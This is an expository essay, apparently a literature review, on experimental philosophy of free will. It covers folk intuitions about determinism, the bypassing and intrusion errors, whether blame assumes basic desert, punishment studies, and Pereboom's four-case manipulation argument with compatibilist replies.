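In one experiment by Clark and colleagues, 106 students first read that people have free will and deserve praise and blame. Half then read an argument that our universe is deterministic, and the other half read an argument that it isn't. When asked whether free will and determinism could both be real, 44 percent of the students who had read the argument for determinism said yes, compared with 21 percent of the others. The researchers infer that determinism threatened something the first group wanted to keep. But those students had also read that different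 past events would have given people different thoughts and so led them to different decisions. This may have made some of them more compatibilist by giving them a better idea of what determinism is.

A second experiment, with 370 students, went partly against the theory. When the description of human behavior was deterministic, 34 percent said it made sense to hold people responsible in general, 42 percent that it made sense to blame a particular murderer, and 55 percent that it made sense to praise a particular donor. Clark and colleagues expected the specific cases to have a smaller effect when the description was not deterministic, because responsibility would then be under no threat, but the effect was about as large. People do seem more willing to assign responsibility when they consider a particular person, but this experiment gives no evidence that they do so to protect responsibility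 from determinism. Better evidence for that motive comes from another of the studies, in which people became less compatibilist after reading that moral responsibility could survive without free will.

### Free will no matter what

Feltz and Melissa Millan suggested that many apparent compatibilists would attribute free will to people under any conditions. In their story, God has always known that John will kill his wife, and this knowledge makes it impossible for John not to kill her. People still tended to say that John was free and responsible. Those who said this about a fated killer also tended to say it about a killer whose actions were determined.

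But in this story John may kill his wife because he wants to, and a compatibilist could blame him for that. James Andow and Cova imagined a magic book that contains everyone's future and forces people to follow it whenever they try to do something else. When the book made John kill his wife against his will, most people said that he was neither free nor responsible. So people who grant free will in deterministic stories do not grant it in every story.

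### Bypassing

The bypassing mistake could explain the incompatibilist answers. Everyone agrees that people would not be responsible if their beliefs and decisions had no effect on their actions, so someone who thinks this is true of people in Universe A may deny that they are responsible without being an incompatibilist.

In an early study, Eddy Nahmias gave participants stories about the Ertans, who live on a planet like ours. Some participants read that psychologists had discovered that anErtan's thoughts, desires and plans completely cause her decisions, and that earlier events completely cause those thoughts, desires and plans. Others read that neuroscientists had discovered the same about the neural processes in her brain. About three-quarters said the Ertans had free will and were responsible in the psychological version, but fewer than a fifth did in the neurological one, although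 both versions are equally deterministic. People seem to be troubled by the thought that neurons cause decisions and the mind doesn't, which is closer to a worry about mechanism than about determinism.

Nahmias and Dylan Murray then asked 249 people about Universe A and a universe that repeatedly starts over in exactly the same way. Participants also rated statements such as "what a person wants has no effect on what they end up doing". The more they agreed with these statements, the less they believed in free will and responsibility, with a correlation of about −0.73. Agreement with the statements was also higher after the general question than after a story about a particular person, which would explain why people blame Bill but don't blame people in general.

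David Rose and Nichols objected that the causation might run the other way. Someone who decides that nobody in Universe A is responsible may then say that decisions there make no difference, because they don't seem like real decisions. Rose and Nichols compared statistical models of the two orders, and the model with their order fitted the answers better.

A simulation in Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* shows why this comparison can't settle the matter. Cova invented 200 participants whose answers about free will depended on how far they made the bypassing mistake. He then added random error to the bypassing scores, as if some people had misread those questions. With the error added, the same kind of software selected the wrong causal order.

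An experiment that changes people's understanding is better evidence than a model of their answers. Murray and Nahmias reworded the stories to make clear that beliefs and desires still help cause actions if determinism is true. Agreement with the bypassing statements fell, and attributions of free will and responsibility rose. This supports their explanation, although the new wording may also have raised these attributions by drawing attention to people's reasons.

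It is less clear what people mean when they agree that wants "have no effect". In an experiment by Cova, a scientist gets a neighbor to kill his aunt by taking control of the neighbor's body, implanting an irresistible urge, or offering him money. Most people agreed with the bypassing statements when the scientist implanted the urge, even though a desire then caused the killing. They apparently took "what he wants" to mean what he wants deep down. Cova uses this result to defend the bypassing explanation against critics who found people's answers contradictory. But it also weakens the charge that people are confused. If they think that nothing in Universe A comes from a person's real self, they may be expressing the incompatibilist's demand for sourcehood in other words.

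### Intrusion

Compatibilist answers may rest on the opposite mistake, intrusion, in which people read some indeterminism into a deterministic story. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked how likely Jeremy was to do something other than what the computer had predicted. The only correct answer is zero. Cova reanalyzed their data, separating the people who answered zero from the rest, and found the following pattern.

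| Question and answer about the chance of acting differently | Free will | Fully morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Particular person, zero chance (212 people) | 48% | 62% |
| Particular person, some chance (238 people) | 78% | 79% |
| People in general, zero chance (70 people) | 21% | 41% |
| People in general, some chance (148 people) | 78% | 82% |

Intrusion is clearly associated with compatibilist answers, and people who answered "zero" attributed much less free will. Yet most of them still held the particular person responsible. Intrusion also doesn't explain the gap between the general and the particular question, because the gap remains among people who answered "zero". Intrusion was actually more common when the question was general. Some of those who gave a small number above zero may also have just doubted that any computer could be so reliable.

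Nadelhoffer, Murray and Murry (2023) reported two further studies in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* and found that 81 percent of 585 people misunderstood determinism in at least one way. In the study that used Universe A, they counted anyone who agreed with even one of four statements as having misunderstood it. Of those tested for bypassing, 98 percent failed, as did 67 percent of those tested for intrusion.

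These tests are too strict. One slip was enough to fail, and the tests also count some philosophers' considered positions as misunderstandings, so we can't use them to measure how many people have misunderstood. The intrusion test counted it as a mistake to agree that John could have decided against French fries even though his decision was completely caused. David Lewis would have agreed, since he held that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise in the sense that matters. Later researchers reused a bypassing statement from these studies, that it is "not up to" a determined killer whether he kills. Van Inwagen would accept that without making any mistake about causes.

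### Measuring the explanations together

Most of these studies looked at one explanation at a time, but *Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, by Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono, measured bypassing, intrusion and the desire to punish in the same 999 Japanese adults. The participants judged a man who poisons his wife in a deterministic universe. Some read about Universe A, some read about a universe that keeps starting over, and some watched a video of the universe that keeps starting over. Only 11 people rejected every mistaken statement about determinism. Twenty-two percent met a looser standard, which required only that their average answer fall on the correct side, and they were more inclined than the rest to call the murderer free.

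Bypassing was associated with less belief in his free will, while intrusion made little difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors. The desire to punish was by far the best predictor of holding him responsible. Together the measures accounted for 46 percent of the variation in judgments of responsibility, but only 14 percent without the desire to punish.

The correlation is weaker support for Clark than it looks, because the researchers measured the desire by asking people whether they wanted the murderer to be "morally blamed" and "punished". People who judge that a murderer is to blame will usually want others to blame him, so the correlation would be high even if the judgment came first and led to the desire.

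### Could people hold both views?

All these explanations treat one set of answers as a mistake. Knobe (2025) argues in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* that researchers should instead accept that people mean it when they say beliefs make no difference in a deterministic universe. By contrast, people say that a computer's output in such a universe would still depend on its data and code. They also think that a person there could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. Knobe concludes that people hold an extreme form of incompatibilism, in which determinism would destroy ordinary human agency. He thinks they also have compatibilist intuitions, and that philosophers start out with the same conflict.

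The comparison with computers is hard to explain if people simply don't understand what "completely caused" means, since they would then get computers wrong too. But a sincere belief can still depend on a mistake. If people reject responsibility in Universe A because they think beliefs have no effects there, a compatibilist can point out that this isn't part of the story.

Samuel Murray replied to Knobe that he and his colleagues had found people who agreed both that a person would act a certain way "no matter what" and that there was a slight chance he would choose otherwise. Murray takes this to mean that people without philosophical training have no concept of determinism, and therefore no view about whether it is compatible with anything.

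A milder possibility is that the two kinds of question make people think about different causes. Gunnar Björnsson and Karl Persson propose that we hold someone responsible when his motives are an important part of how we explain what he did. A description of a universe running on from its first moment makes motives seem unimportant, while a story about Bill and his secretary makes them seem important, so neither answer has to be an error. In a study of 142 people, Chris Weigel found that imagining hearing about Bill in a few years rather than a few days made people more likely to say that his decision was not free. Psychologists think that people consider distant events more abstractly, so this fits the idea that abstract thinking itself makes people more likely to give incompatibilist answers.

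### What choosing feels like

Researchers can also ask people about free will without describing a hypothetical universe. When Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked 180 people what it means to have free will, 65 percent mentioned the ability to make a choice, 33 percent doing what you want, and 29 percent acting without constraints. None of these seems to require indeterminism, though people may leave what they take for granted out of a short definition.

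Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025) tested Sapolsky's claim that free will would require independence from every influence beyond our control. In *What does "free will" mean?* they gave 197 Americans stories in which a person's preferences, genes, brain function or exposure to advertising shaped what he did. Most said he had free will in all four cases, but not in a fifth involving a drug that made people comply. Sapolsky's standard is evidently not the everyday one. Incompatibilists can easily accept this, because an influence can shape a choice without determining it.

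Incompatibilists have often appealed instead to the experience of deliberating. When Martin hesitated at the cash machine, it presumably seemed to him that he could type the PIN or walk away. The question is whether it seemed that he could do either with everything up to that moment exactly the same. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono 2026) reviews the few experiments on this, which have conflicting results.

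In 2004 Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 students to recall a hard decision and say what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". Sixty-two percent meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their thoughts or desires. Thirty-five percent meant that they could have even if everything had been the same.

Oisín Deery, Matthew Bedke and Nichols got the opposite result in 2013. They had people choose which of two charities would receive real money, and kept only those who said they had felt they could choose either. They then taught these participants what it would mean for everything to be completely caused by earlier events, and tested their understanding. The participants mostly agreed that, if this were true, they could not really have chosen differently, with an average rating of 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who only imagined choosing gave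 similar answers.

The feeling that our choices are undetermined may just be uncertainty about what we will do, which is compatible with determinism. Deery and colleagues tried to rule this out with a game in which one of two buttons earned a bonus. Participants didn't think determinism would conflict with their uncertainty about which button earned it. But Honma and colleagues point out that the relevant uncertainty is about which button one will press, and Deery and colleagues never asked about that. Participants had also just been taught about determinism when they were asked to recall what choosing had felt like, and the lesson may have changed their memory. We don't yet know whether choices feel undetermined, and they may feel that way to some people but not to others.

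### Why people think their choices are undetermined

Most people did say that our world is like Universe B, and children as young as four say that people could have done something other than what they did. In *Bound* (2015), Nichols suggests that this is because we assume we can see everything that influences our choice when we look inward. We find only a handful of reasons and desires, none of which seems to force our choice, so we conclude that nothing forces it.

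The first step of that reasoning is unsound, because people are unaware of many influences on their choices. If Nichols is right, we would believe that our choices are undetermined whether or not they are, so the belief is not evidence for libertarianism, though it could still be true.

Cova doubts that people believe this as firmly as Nichols supposes. He and Thibaut Giraud asked 4,430 volunteers to imagine being stuck in a time loop and to say whether, if they didn't intervene, the people around them would always act the same way. Seventy-two percent said yes. Of these, 91 percent held a man responsible for a murder he commits every time the loop repeats, and 79 percent said that he acts freely. Whether anyone could talk him out of it made almost no difference to their answers, which is surprising if people think of free will as responsiveness to reasons. However, the loop doesn't fully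 capture determinism, because I might expect a friend to order the same coffee every time without thinking that she has to.

### A study that could decide

Researchers have repeatedly found that people deny responsibility in a deterministic universe when the question is general, but often affirm it when they read about a particular wrongdoer. They have also shown that many people misread the stories, in both directions. We still don't know what people would say if they understood determinism. Excluding those who fail a comprehension test isn't enough to find out, because those who pass may be unusual in other ways. Hannikainen's results suggest they could be more reflective, for example, and so more inclined toward incompatibilism.

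A better study would assign corrections at random. Some participants would read a passage explaining that beliefs and decisions are among the causes of what people do in Universe A. Others would read that a different decision has no chance of occurring if the past and the laws are the same. A third group would read both passages, and a fourth would read neither. Within each group, some people would judge responsibility in general, and others would judge the responsibility of a wrongdoer, a benefactor or someone ordering lunch. The researchers would compare the full groups, including participants who still misunderstood. They would test understanding only with statements that compatibilists and incompatibilists answer the same way.

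The competing interpretations predict different results. If people are compatibilists who make the bypassing mistake, most of those who read both corrections should say people can be responsible even when the question is general. If they are incompatibilists misled by intrusion, they should attribute less responsibility in every story once they accept that no other decision was possible. If they have both intuitions, the gap between answers to general and particular questions should remain after the corrections. If the wish to blame explains the gap, the gap should shrink when nobody has done anything wrong. And if Murray is right that there is no folk concept of determinism, small changes in wording should keep changing people's answers, and the same person should often answer differently a week later.

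Most tests of comprehension have used Western participants, so the study would have to run in several countries. Writing the corrections would be the hardest part. Nahmias and colleagues warned in 2005 that helping people to "see the implications" of determinism can amount to arguing for one side, so compatibilists and incompatibilists would have to agree on every sentence before participants read it.

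## Do blame and punishment in ordinary life assume basic desert?

Ruth tells her friend Ines that she is seeing a psychiatrist and asks her to keep it secret. Both women want the same promotion. Ines tells their manager about the psychiatrist, knowing this is wrong, and gets the job. When Ruth finds out, she shouts at Ines and stops answering her calls. Ruth would say that Ines deserves this treatment.

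Skeptics deny only basic desert, which depends only on what a person knowingly did. Ruth may be using "deserves" in that sense, or she may mean that friendships couldn't last if people betrayed each other without consequences. If people seldom rely on basic desert when they blame one another, most of ordinary life could go on as before even if skeptics are right.

### How much depends on it

Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, argue that basic desert is what matters in practice. To isolate it, they imagine an all-knowing judge who decides how to treat people in an afterlife, where nothing the judge does can protect, deter or improve anyone. If it could still be right for the judge to treat Ines even slightly worse because of what she did to Ruth, then Ines is responsible in the sense skeptics deny. Since the judge makes no mistakes,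 people who oppose harsh punishment only because courts convict the innocent can set that worry aside.

Some philosophers say that responsible people deserve resentment but not necessarily punishment. Caruso and Morris reply that blaming someone to her face usually hurts her. If the only justification for hurting her is that she deserves it, blame resembles punishment, and Ruth's shouting would be a small penalty.

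Some evidence about ordinary people comes from Azim Shariff and colleagues. In a 2014 study of 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retributive punishment, but not of punishment meant to benefit society. In another study, some participants read a passage by Francis Crick that rejected free will and described people as mechanisms, while others read something unrelated. All of them then recommended a prison term for a man who had beaten someone to death. They read that he would first receive a treatment almost certain to stop him from reoffending, and that keeping him in prison afterwards would deter nobody. People who had read Crick recommended about five years, and the others about ten.

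Since prison could do no further good, the people who recommended it probably thought the killer deserved it. It is less clear whether their view of desert depended on free will. People who read the Crick passage still recommended five years, perhaps because it only weakened their belief in free will, or because part of the wish to punish doesn't depend on that belief. The passage may also have led some readers to make the bypassing mistake of thinking that the killer's decision made no difference.

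Madigan (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Basic Desert?*, argues that we don't have enough reason to think everyday practices assume basic desert as widely as skeptics say. Skeptics conclude that if nobody has basic desert, we are making a widespread mistake and should adopt different practices. Madigan replies that skepticism matters only in proportion to how widely our practices assume basic desert. This argument could be correct even if nobody deserves anything, so it doesn't defend basic desert.

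Everyday cases give Madigan's doubt some support. A referee sends off a player for a dangerous tackle, and a teacher fails a student for copying. Both might say "you deserved it", but both can also appeal to rules that serve a purpose. People usually have several justifications at once and no need to separate them. Shariff's story removed every justification except desert, so it shows that many people will fall back on desert in that situation, but not that they rely on it the rest of the time.

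Caruso and Morris can still say that the practices that rely on basic desert are among the most serious. They quote the philosopher Neil Levy, who points out that heavier penalties need stronger justifications. Imprisoning people for decades could depend on basic desert even if most quarrels between friends do not.

### What it means to deserve blame

Whether Ruth relies on basic desert depends on what she would be claiming. *Responsibility, Free Will, and the Concept of Basic Desert* (Menges, 2022) sets three conditions that an account of deserved blame should meet. The blame in question does real harm, such as an angry confrontation.

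- A person who deserves blame cannot demand that it stop, or demand an apology or compensation for it. Ines can beg Ruth to go easy on her, but it would be odd for her to say, "I deserve your anger, and you owe me an apology for it."
- There is something to be said for blaming her, even if other considerations outweigh it.
- Skeptics and their opponents can both accept the account and still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame.

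Menges argues that three well-known accounts of basic desert fail. Michael McKenna holds that the harm involved in blaming a blameworthy person is good in itself, as part of a valuable moral exchange. Menges objects that people are entitled to refuse things that are good in themselves. Even if a friendship between two people would be good in itself, it would be wrong to use magic to make them friends against their will. McKenna's account also implies that anyone who thinks harm is never good in itself must be a skeptic about basic desert, whatever they believe about control.

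Dana Nelkin compares deserved blame to laughter, which is a fitting response to a funny joke. Menges replies that a racist joke can also be funny, but the people it mocks can still demand an apology from those who laugh. Caruso and Morris say that deserved blame is justified unless strong reasons count against it. Menges answers with Joel Feinberg's case of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker is justified but still owes the owner compensation.

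On Menges's own account, people who deserve blame have forfeited their claim not to be blamed, and there is reason to blame them. He admits that not everyone will accept the condition about demands. If Ruth could make all the same points without hurting Ines, some people would say Ines deserves the anger but can still demand the gentler treatment.

Vaidyanathan, in *Responsibility skeptics should be more skeptical*, objects that Menges leaves out some of the blame that skeptics should question. Ruth's silence could be an example. It may hurt Ines more than the shouting did, but Ines can't have forfeited a claim to have her calls answered, because she never had one. Vaidyanathan proposes that in disputed blame, the wrongdoer's interests no longer count against hurting her as they normally would.

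### What Ines might deserve

One answer is that Ines deserves to suffer. The legal philosopher Michael S. Moore holds that the suffering a guilty person deserves is enough to justify punishing him. Bauer and Poama (2020) tested his theory on the public in *Does suffering suffice?* If Moore's view applies to Ines, there is a reason for her to suffer even if it does Ruth no good and teaches Ines nothing. This answer seems to require Ines to have had the most control over what she did. If causes from before her birth made the betrayal inevitable, it looks like bad luck that she is the one who ought to suffer, and the skeptic's case is at its most persuasive.

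One can reject basic desert without taking a view on free will. T. M. Scanlon called the idea that it is good for wrongdoers to suffer "morally repugnant", and he thinks that no one would deserve harsh treatment even if their choices were undetermined.

Ines may instead deserve to feel guilty. *Responsibility and Desert* (Piovarchy, 2025) reviews McKenna's book of the same name, in which McKenna argues that blame and punishment both aim at a fitting kind of guilt. McKenna compares the pain of blame to grief. Grief hurts, but it would be worse to lose people we love and not grieve. Piovarchy asks why punishment should continue once the wrongdoer feels guilty, since it has then achieved its aim. McKenna can answer that further punishment is still a fitting response to the original wrong.

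To feel this guilt, Ines must be able to recognize that she wronged Ruth and to care about it. She must therefore be responsive to reasons, but she doesn't obviously have to be the ultimate source of her character. The comparison with grief even suggests that guilt doesn't require desert, because bereaved people don't deserve their grief. A skeptic could accept that guilt is painful and that Ines ought to feel it, but deny that she deserves the pain. Similarly, Randolph Clarke once suggested that if someone else had secretly designed a man's personality, it might be appropriate for the man to feel guilty when he mistreats people, though he might not deserve to suffer the unpleasantness.

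If what Ines deserves is other people's blame, Menges's account applies, and the question is what it takes to forfeit a claim. Some control is clearly necessary. A man pushed through a shop window keeps his claim against the shopkeeper's anger. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether Ines must also have had control over what made her disloyal. If skeptics are right, she keeps her claim, and Ruth is in the position of the hiker in the cabin. Ruth's shouting might be justified because it protects Ruth or leads Ines to change, but Ruth would owe her some expression of regret. Few people in Ruth's place would accept that, so on this account skepticism would change everyday life a good deal.

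Finally, Ines may deserve protest. *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* (Vicens, 2022) argues that people can basically deserve protest even if they lack free will. The betrayal revealed that Ines cared more about a promotion than about Ruth, and taking a stand against that is a fitting response to what Ines did and what she is like, even if it has no good effects. Robert Adams imagines the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer refusing to salute the Nazis, which would have been dangerous and useless but still admirable.

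Vicens separates desert from the question of who is entitled to complain. A wife who is always late shouldn't blame her husband for making them late, but her hypocrisy doesn't affect what he deserves. Vicens also uses Caruso and Morris's example of a judge who could condemn evil that people could not have avoided, and then reform everyone without punishing anyone.

Protest seems to require very little control. Ines's act has to express her values, but she need not have chosen those values or been able to act against them. Skeptics such as Pereboom already accept protest, but Pereboom justifies it by its good effects, whereas Vicens thinks it could be justified even if it had none.

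A more serious difficulty is that protest can hurt. Vicens says that protest need not aim at suffering, but Ruth knows that Ines will suffer if Ruth confronts her. Even if Ruth has no cruel aim, that doesn't show that Ines has lost her claim against being harmed. Vicens has a good case for protest that Ines never hears, but a weaker one for the confrontation that Ruth probably wants.

### What people want when they punish

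Experiments can help show which of these ideas people rely on when they punish. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) compared desert with deterrence. The researchers had 336 Princeton students read about a crime and choose a punishment. Some read about a man who embezzled money, for example, and others about one who dumped toxic waste for profit. The researchers also varied how easy the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would receive. Someone who wants to deter crime should punish hard-to-detect crimes more severely, because potential offenders will give less weight to a penalty they expect to escape.

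The average punishment rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a 7-point scale when the crime was more serious or the motive worse. Detection and publicity made almost no difference. In a second experiment, 96 students sentenced the same offender three times. Their first sentences averaged 3.8. The average was 3.7 when they were told to give him what he deserved and 4.8 when they were told to deter others. In a third experiment, with 351 students, most supported both aims, but again only the offender's motive affected the sentence. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, had already found that the risk of reoffending didn't affect sentences.

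These students matched punishment to wrongdoing, but Rawls's judge does the same within an institution justified by its good effects. People who want to prevent harm also have reason to punish more harmful crimes more severely. The students' indifference to detection rates is better evidence that they weren't aiming at deterrence, particularly since 68 percent of students in a preliminary study recognized that detection rates matter to deterrence. But it doesn't show that they considered desert basic.

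Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, removed the possible benefits of punishment and used real money. In Zurich, 111 men played 54 games, each with different partners. A player could give five Swiss francs to a trustee, who received a multiple of it and returned half, a quarter or nothing. The player could then pay to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc spent. In some games the trustee would never learn that anyone had punished him.

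Players punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning a fair share, even when the punishment was secret and the victim was somebody else. They punished less if a computer had chosen the unfair return, so envy of the trustee's money can't be the whole explanation. Secret punishment can't deter a trustee, make him feel guilty or show him that he did wrong. It can only leave him poorer, though it might also be a symbolic protest by the punisher, like Bonhoeffer's. But players spent more on punishment when the trustee would find out. Asked afterwards about their reasons, they rated retribution at only 1.75 out of 5 and deterrence at 3.06.

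Other researchers have asked whether punishers want the offender to suffer or to understand. *What makes revenge satisfactory* (Gollwitzer and Denzler, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which people showed more signs of satisfaction when they had taken revenge and the offender indicated that he understood why. The experiment measured satisfaction indirectly, by how readily aggressive words came to mind. *A Painful Message* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 514 American adults read about thefts and robberies. Participants were less punitive if the offender had suffered from his punishment or understood that he had done wrong. Suffering and understanding together had no greater effect than either alone, which suggests that people accept one as a substitute for the other.

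Understanding doesn't always matter more than suffering. Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer, in *What stops revenge taking?*, found that people reduced their later punishments most after seeing their opponent in pain, while sadness and spoken signs of suffering had no such effect. Punishment also isn't just a way to send a message. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports two experiments in which letting players tell an unfair partner how they felt reduced punishment only slightly.

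Bauer and Poama tested Moore's claim more directly. About 900 people read about a rapist who had served ten years in prison. An injury had made him harmless, and his sentence would deter nobody. The versions differed in whether he was very happy in prison, very unhappy or neither, and in whether he wrote apologies and offered to help victims. People rated from 0 to 10 how fully justice had been done. Ratings were about 0.6 points higher when he was very unhappy than when he was very happy, and about 1.2 points higher when he apologized and offered help than when he did not. The 0.6-point difference may understate the importance of suffering, because even the happy prisoner had lost ten years of freedom.

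Bauer and Poama also asked the same people what punishment is for. When they answered in their own words, only 12 percent mentioned suffering, while 35 percent mentioned deterrence and 32 percent rehabilitation. Yet 70 percent leaned toward saying that criminals deserve to suffer even if it benefits no one. Many people apparently believe in something like basic desert without thinking of it as the main reason to punish. If so, Caruso and Morris are right that the belief is common, and Madigan may still be right that practice seldom depends on it. But none of these experiments studied friends, and Ruth may want something that strangers can't give each other, such as proof that Ines still cares about her.

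## Could anyone deserve blame if every action were determined?

Many people in these experiments thought that a criminal could deserve to suffer even if the suffering helped nobody. Compatibilists who agree have to explain what kind of control could make this true if earlier events fix every choice. They often begin with ordinary excuses. We don't blame a man who knocks over a vase during a seizure, but we do blame a man who throws one at his wife. If determinism is true, earlier causes settled both events, so determinism can't explain why we treat them differently. Like Frankfurt, many compatibilists therefore look for the difference in how each action came about.

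### Wanting the desire one acts on

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that people act freely when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of two drug addicts. Each wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and neither can resist the craving. The unwilling addict wishes that her craving would not win, so she does not take the drug of her own free will. The willing addict is content to be moved by her craving, so she does take it of her own free will, although she could not have done anything else.

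A person's desires can fit together in this way even if determinism is true. But she can be torn about which desires she wants to have, so it isn't clear why these higher desires should count as what she really wants. The theory also leaves out where the desires came from. If the drug or a hypnotist had made the willing addict content with her addiction, her desires would fit together just as well, but it is hard to believe that she would be free.

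### Responding to reasons

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) base responsibility on the process, or "mechanism", that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, a habit or a craving. They argue that a person has the control that responsibility requires if this mechanism is his own and responds to reasons.

We test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by imagining the same mechanism in situations where the reasons are different and asking what the person would do. A deterministic process can pass this test. A thermostat that was bound to switch on at noon would still have stayed off if the room had been warmer. Jones also passes in Frankfurt's story about the lie, because Black never interferes and so plays no part in the process by which Jones decides.

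Responding to reasons involves receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose in line with the reasons one recognizes. Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity. A responsible person must recognize reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. Someone who saw a $1,000 fine as a good reason not to steal, but not a $2,000 fine, would not meet this requirement. Reactivity requires only that, in some possible situation, the same mechanism would lead the person to act differently because there was good reason to.

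They call this combination moderate reasons-responsiveness. A stronger standard, requiring that a person would always do what he had most reason to do, would excuse everyone who acts from weakness of will. A weaker standard, requiring only that he would recognize and act on one good reason in some possible situation, would count people as responsible even if their grasp of reasons made no sense.

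The mechanism must also be the person's own, and people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. As children grow up, they learn from good evidence that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly resent or thank them for what they choose. If a neuroscientist secretly gave a man a new way of reasoning overnight, the new mechanism might respond well to reasons, but he would never have taken responsibility for acting on it. The theory treats the hypnotist case the same way.

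### An addict and a thief

Suppose that Martin steals money from his grandmother at a cash machine. He is receptive to reasons, because he knew that the money wasn't his and saw that he could ask his brother for a loan. He is also reactive to them, because he would have walked away if a neighbor had been standing behind him. He decided by deliberating, as he has done since childhood, and he has long accepted that people may blame him for what he decides. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, he is responsible for the theft even if his genes, his father and his debts made it inevitable.

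Nora may be just as receptive. She knows that stealing is wrong and hates doing it. But if nothing would have stopped her, not even a police officer in the room, her craving is not reactive and she is not responsible for taking the money, though she may still be responsible for earlier choices that led to her addiction. If the officer would have stopped her, she is responsible for the theft under the theory.

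The theory has more trouble if only an extreme event, such as a fire in the house, would have stopped her. One such situation is enough for reactivity, so Nora would be as responsible as Martin, which seems unfair. Alfred Mele raised this kind of objection with the example of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would do it only if there were a fire. Some philosophers who otherwise accept the theory answer that responsibility comes in degrees. The more the situation would have to change before Nora responded to reasons, the less responsible she is.

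Skeptics can agree that Martin and Nora differ in this way, and that the difference matters when we decide how to treat them. But they deny that abilities like Martin's are enough for basic desert. Pereboom supports this view by describing a man who has all of these abilities but doesn't seem to deserve blame.

### Professor Plum

Caruso (2014) summarizes the current version of Pereboom's argument. In it, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman named White for his own advantage, and does so. He meets all the main compatibilist conditions. The decision is in character, since he often gives selfish reasons too much weight. His desire to kill is not irresistible, and he wants to act on it. He would have spared White if he had expected worse consequences for himself, and he usually does the right thing when he has little to gain from doing wrong. All of this holds in four cases, which differ only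 in what causes him to reason as he does.

1. In the original version of Case 1, from 2001, neuroscientists have built Plum and use radio signals to produce his every state from moment to moment. In the 2014 version, they press a button just before he starts to think about White. This makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he decides to kill her, which he would not otherwise have done.
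2. In Case 2, neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. As they intended, this leads inevitably to his decision to kill White.
3. In Case 3, Plum's community trains him to reason in the same selfish way, before he is old enough to prevent or change the training.
4. In Case 4, Plum grows up in normal circumstances in a deterministic universe. The past and the laws of nature determine that he will reason selfishly and kill White.

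Pereboom expects us to find that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and challenges compatibilists to say where he becomes responsible. Case 2 adds a delay between what the neuroscientists do and what Plum decides, but it seems arbitrary to say that forty years make him responsible when a few seconds do not. Case 3 replaces the neuroscientists with a strict community, and Case 4 replaces the community with ordinary causes. If none of these changes affects Plum's responsibility, he is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Replying that many small differences add up wouldn't help, because Pereboom claims that the differences are irrelevant, however large they are.

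Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in any of the cases because factors beyond his control determine his decision. To rule out the alternative explanation that Plum is excused in the early cases because other people are using him, Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance and has the same effects on Plum. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible, and concludes that Plum can be excused even if nobody planned what he does.

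### Who controls Plum?

In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) distinguishes two compatibilist replies to the argument. A soft-line reply accepts that a manipulated person is not responsible, but finds a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. A hard-line reply accepts that there is no relevant difference, and denies that the manipulated person is clearly not responsible.

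Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, mainly takes the soft line against the 2001 version. The neuroscientists are supposed to produce Plum's every state while Plum regulates his own behavior, and she asks which of them is really in control. If the neuroscientists only pass signals along, each of Plum's thoughts still causes the next, though by an unusual route, so he is in control and there is no clear reason to excuse him. If they decide for themselves what he will think next, his thoughts have no effect on one another, and he isn't an agent at all, even if his experience is exactly like ours. In an ordinary deterministic world, by contrast, a person's earlier thoughts do cause his later ones.

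This is a convincing account of what goes wrong when someone takes over a person's mind moment by moment. Demetriou extends it to Case 2 by supposing that the program keeps controlling Plum throughout his life, as the neuroscientists did. But she admits that it fails if the program only gives Plum his starting character and then leaves him alone. Pereboom's 2014 wording suggests that the program does leave him alone, since Plum is "just like an ordinary human being" apart from how his life began.

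The new Case 1 also avoids most of her objection, because the neuroscientists act on Plum only once and his own reasoning then leads him to act. Pereboom compares the button to everyday influences on reasoning, such as news that the home team has lost, which can make someone more selfish for a while. Nobody thinks such news destroys a person's ability to act.

Shoemaker, in a review of Pereboom's *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, replies that we need to know what kind of person Plum was before the neuroscientists pressed the button. If he was selfish only about small things and had never wanted to hurt anyone, the button made him act out of character. That would excuse him, but nothing similar happens in the other cases. If he had hated White for years and practiced by killing rats, the button is just another nudge, and Plum seems responsible. Pereboom could say that even a nudge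 excuses a person if it determines what he does, but a compatibilist has no reason to accept that without further argument.

Fischer's position combines the two kinds of reply. Pereboom writes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer excuses Plum in Case 1, where the manipulation is direct and immediate, because the mechanism isn't Plum's own. But Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the neuroscientists act only at the start of his life. Pereboom says the delay itself can't matter, but Fischer's theory implies that what happens during it does, because Plum grows up and has time to take responsibility for how he reasons.

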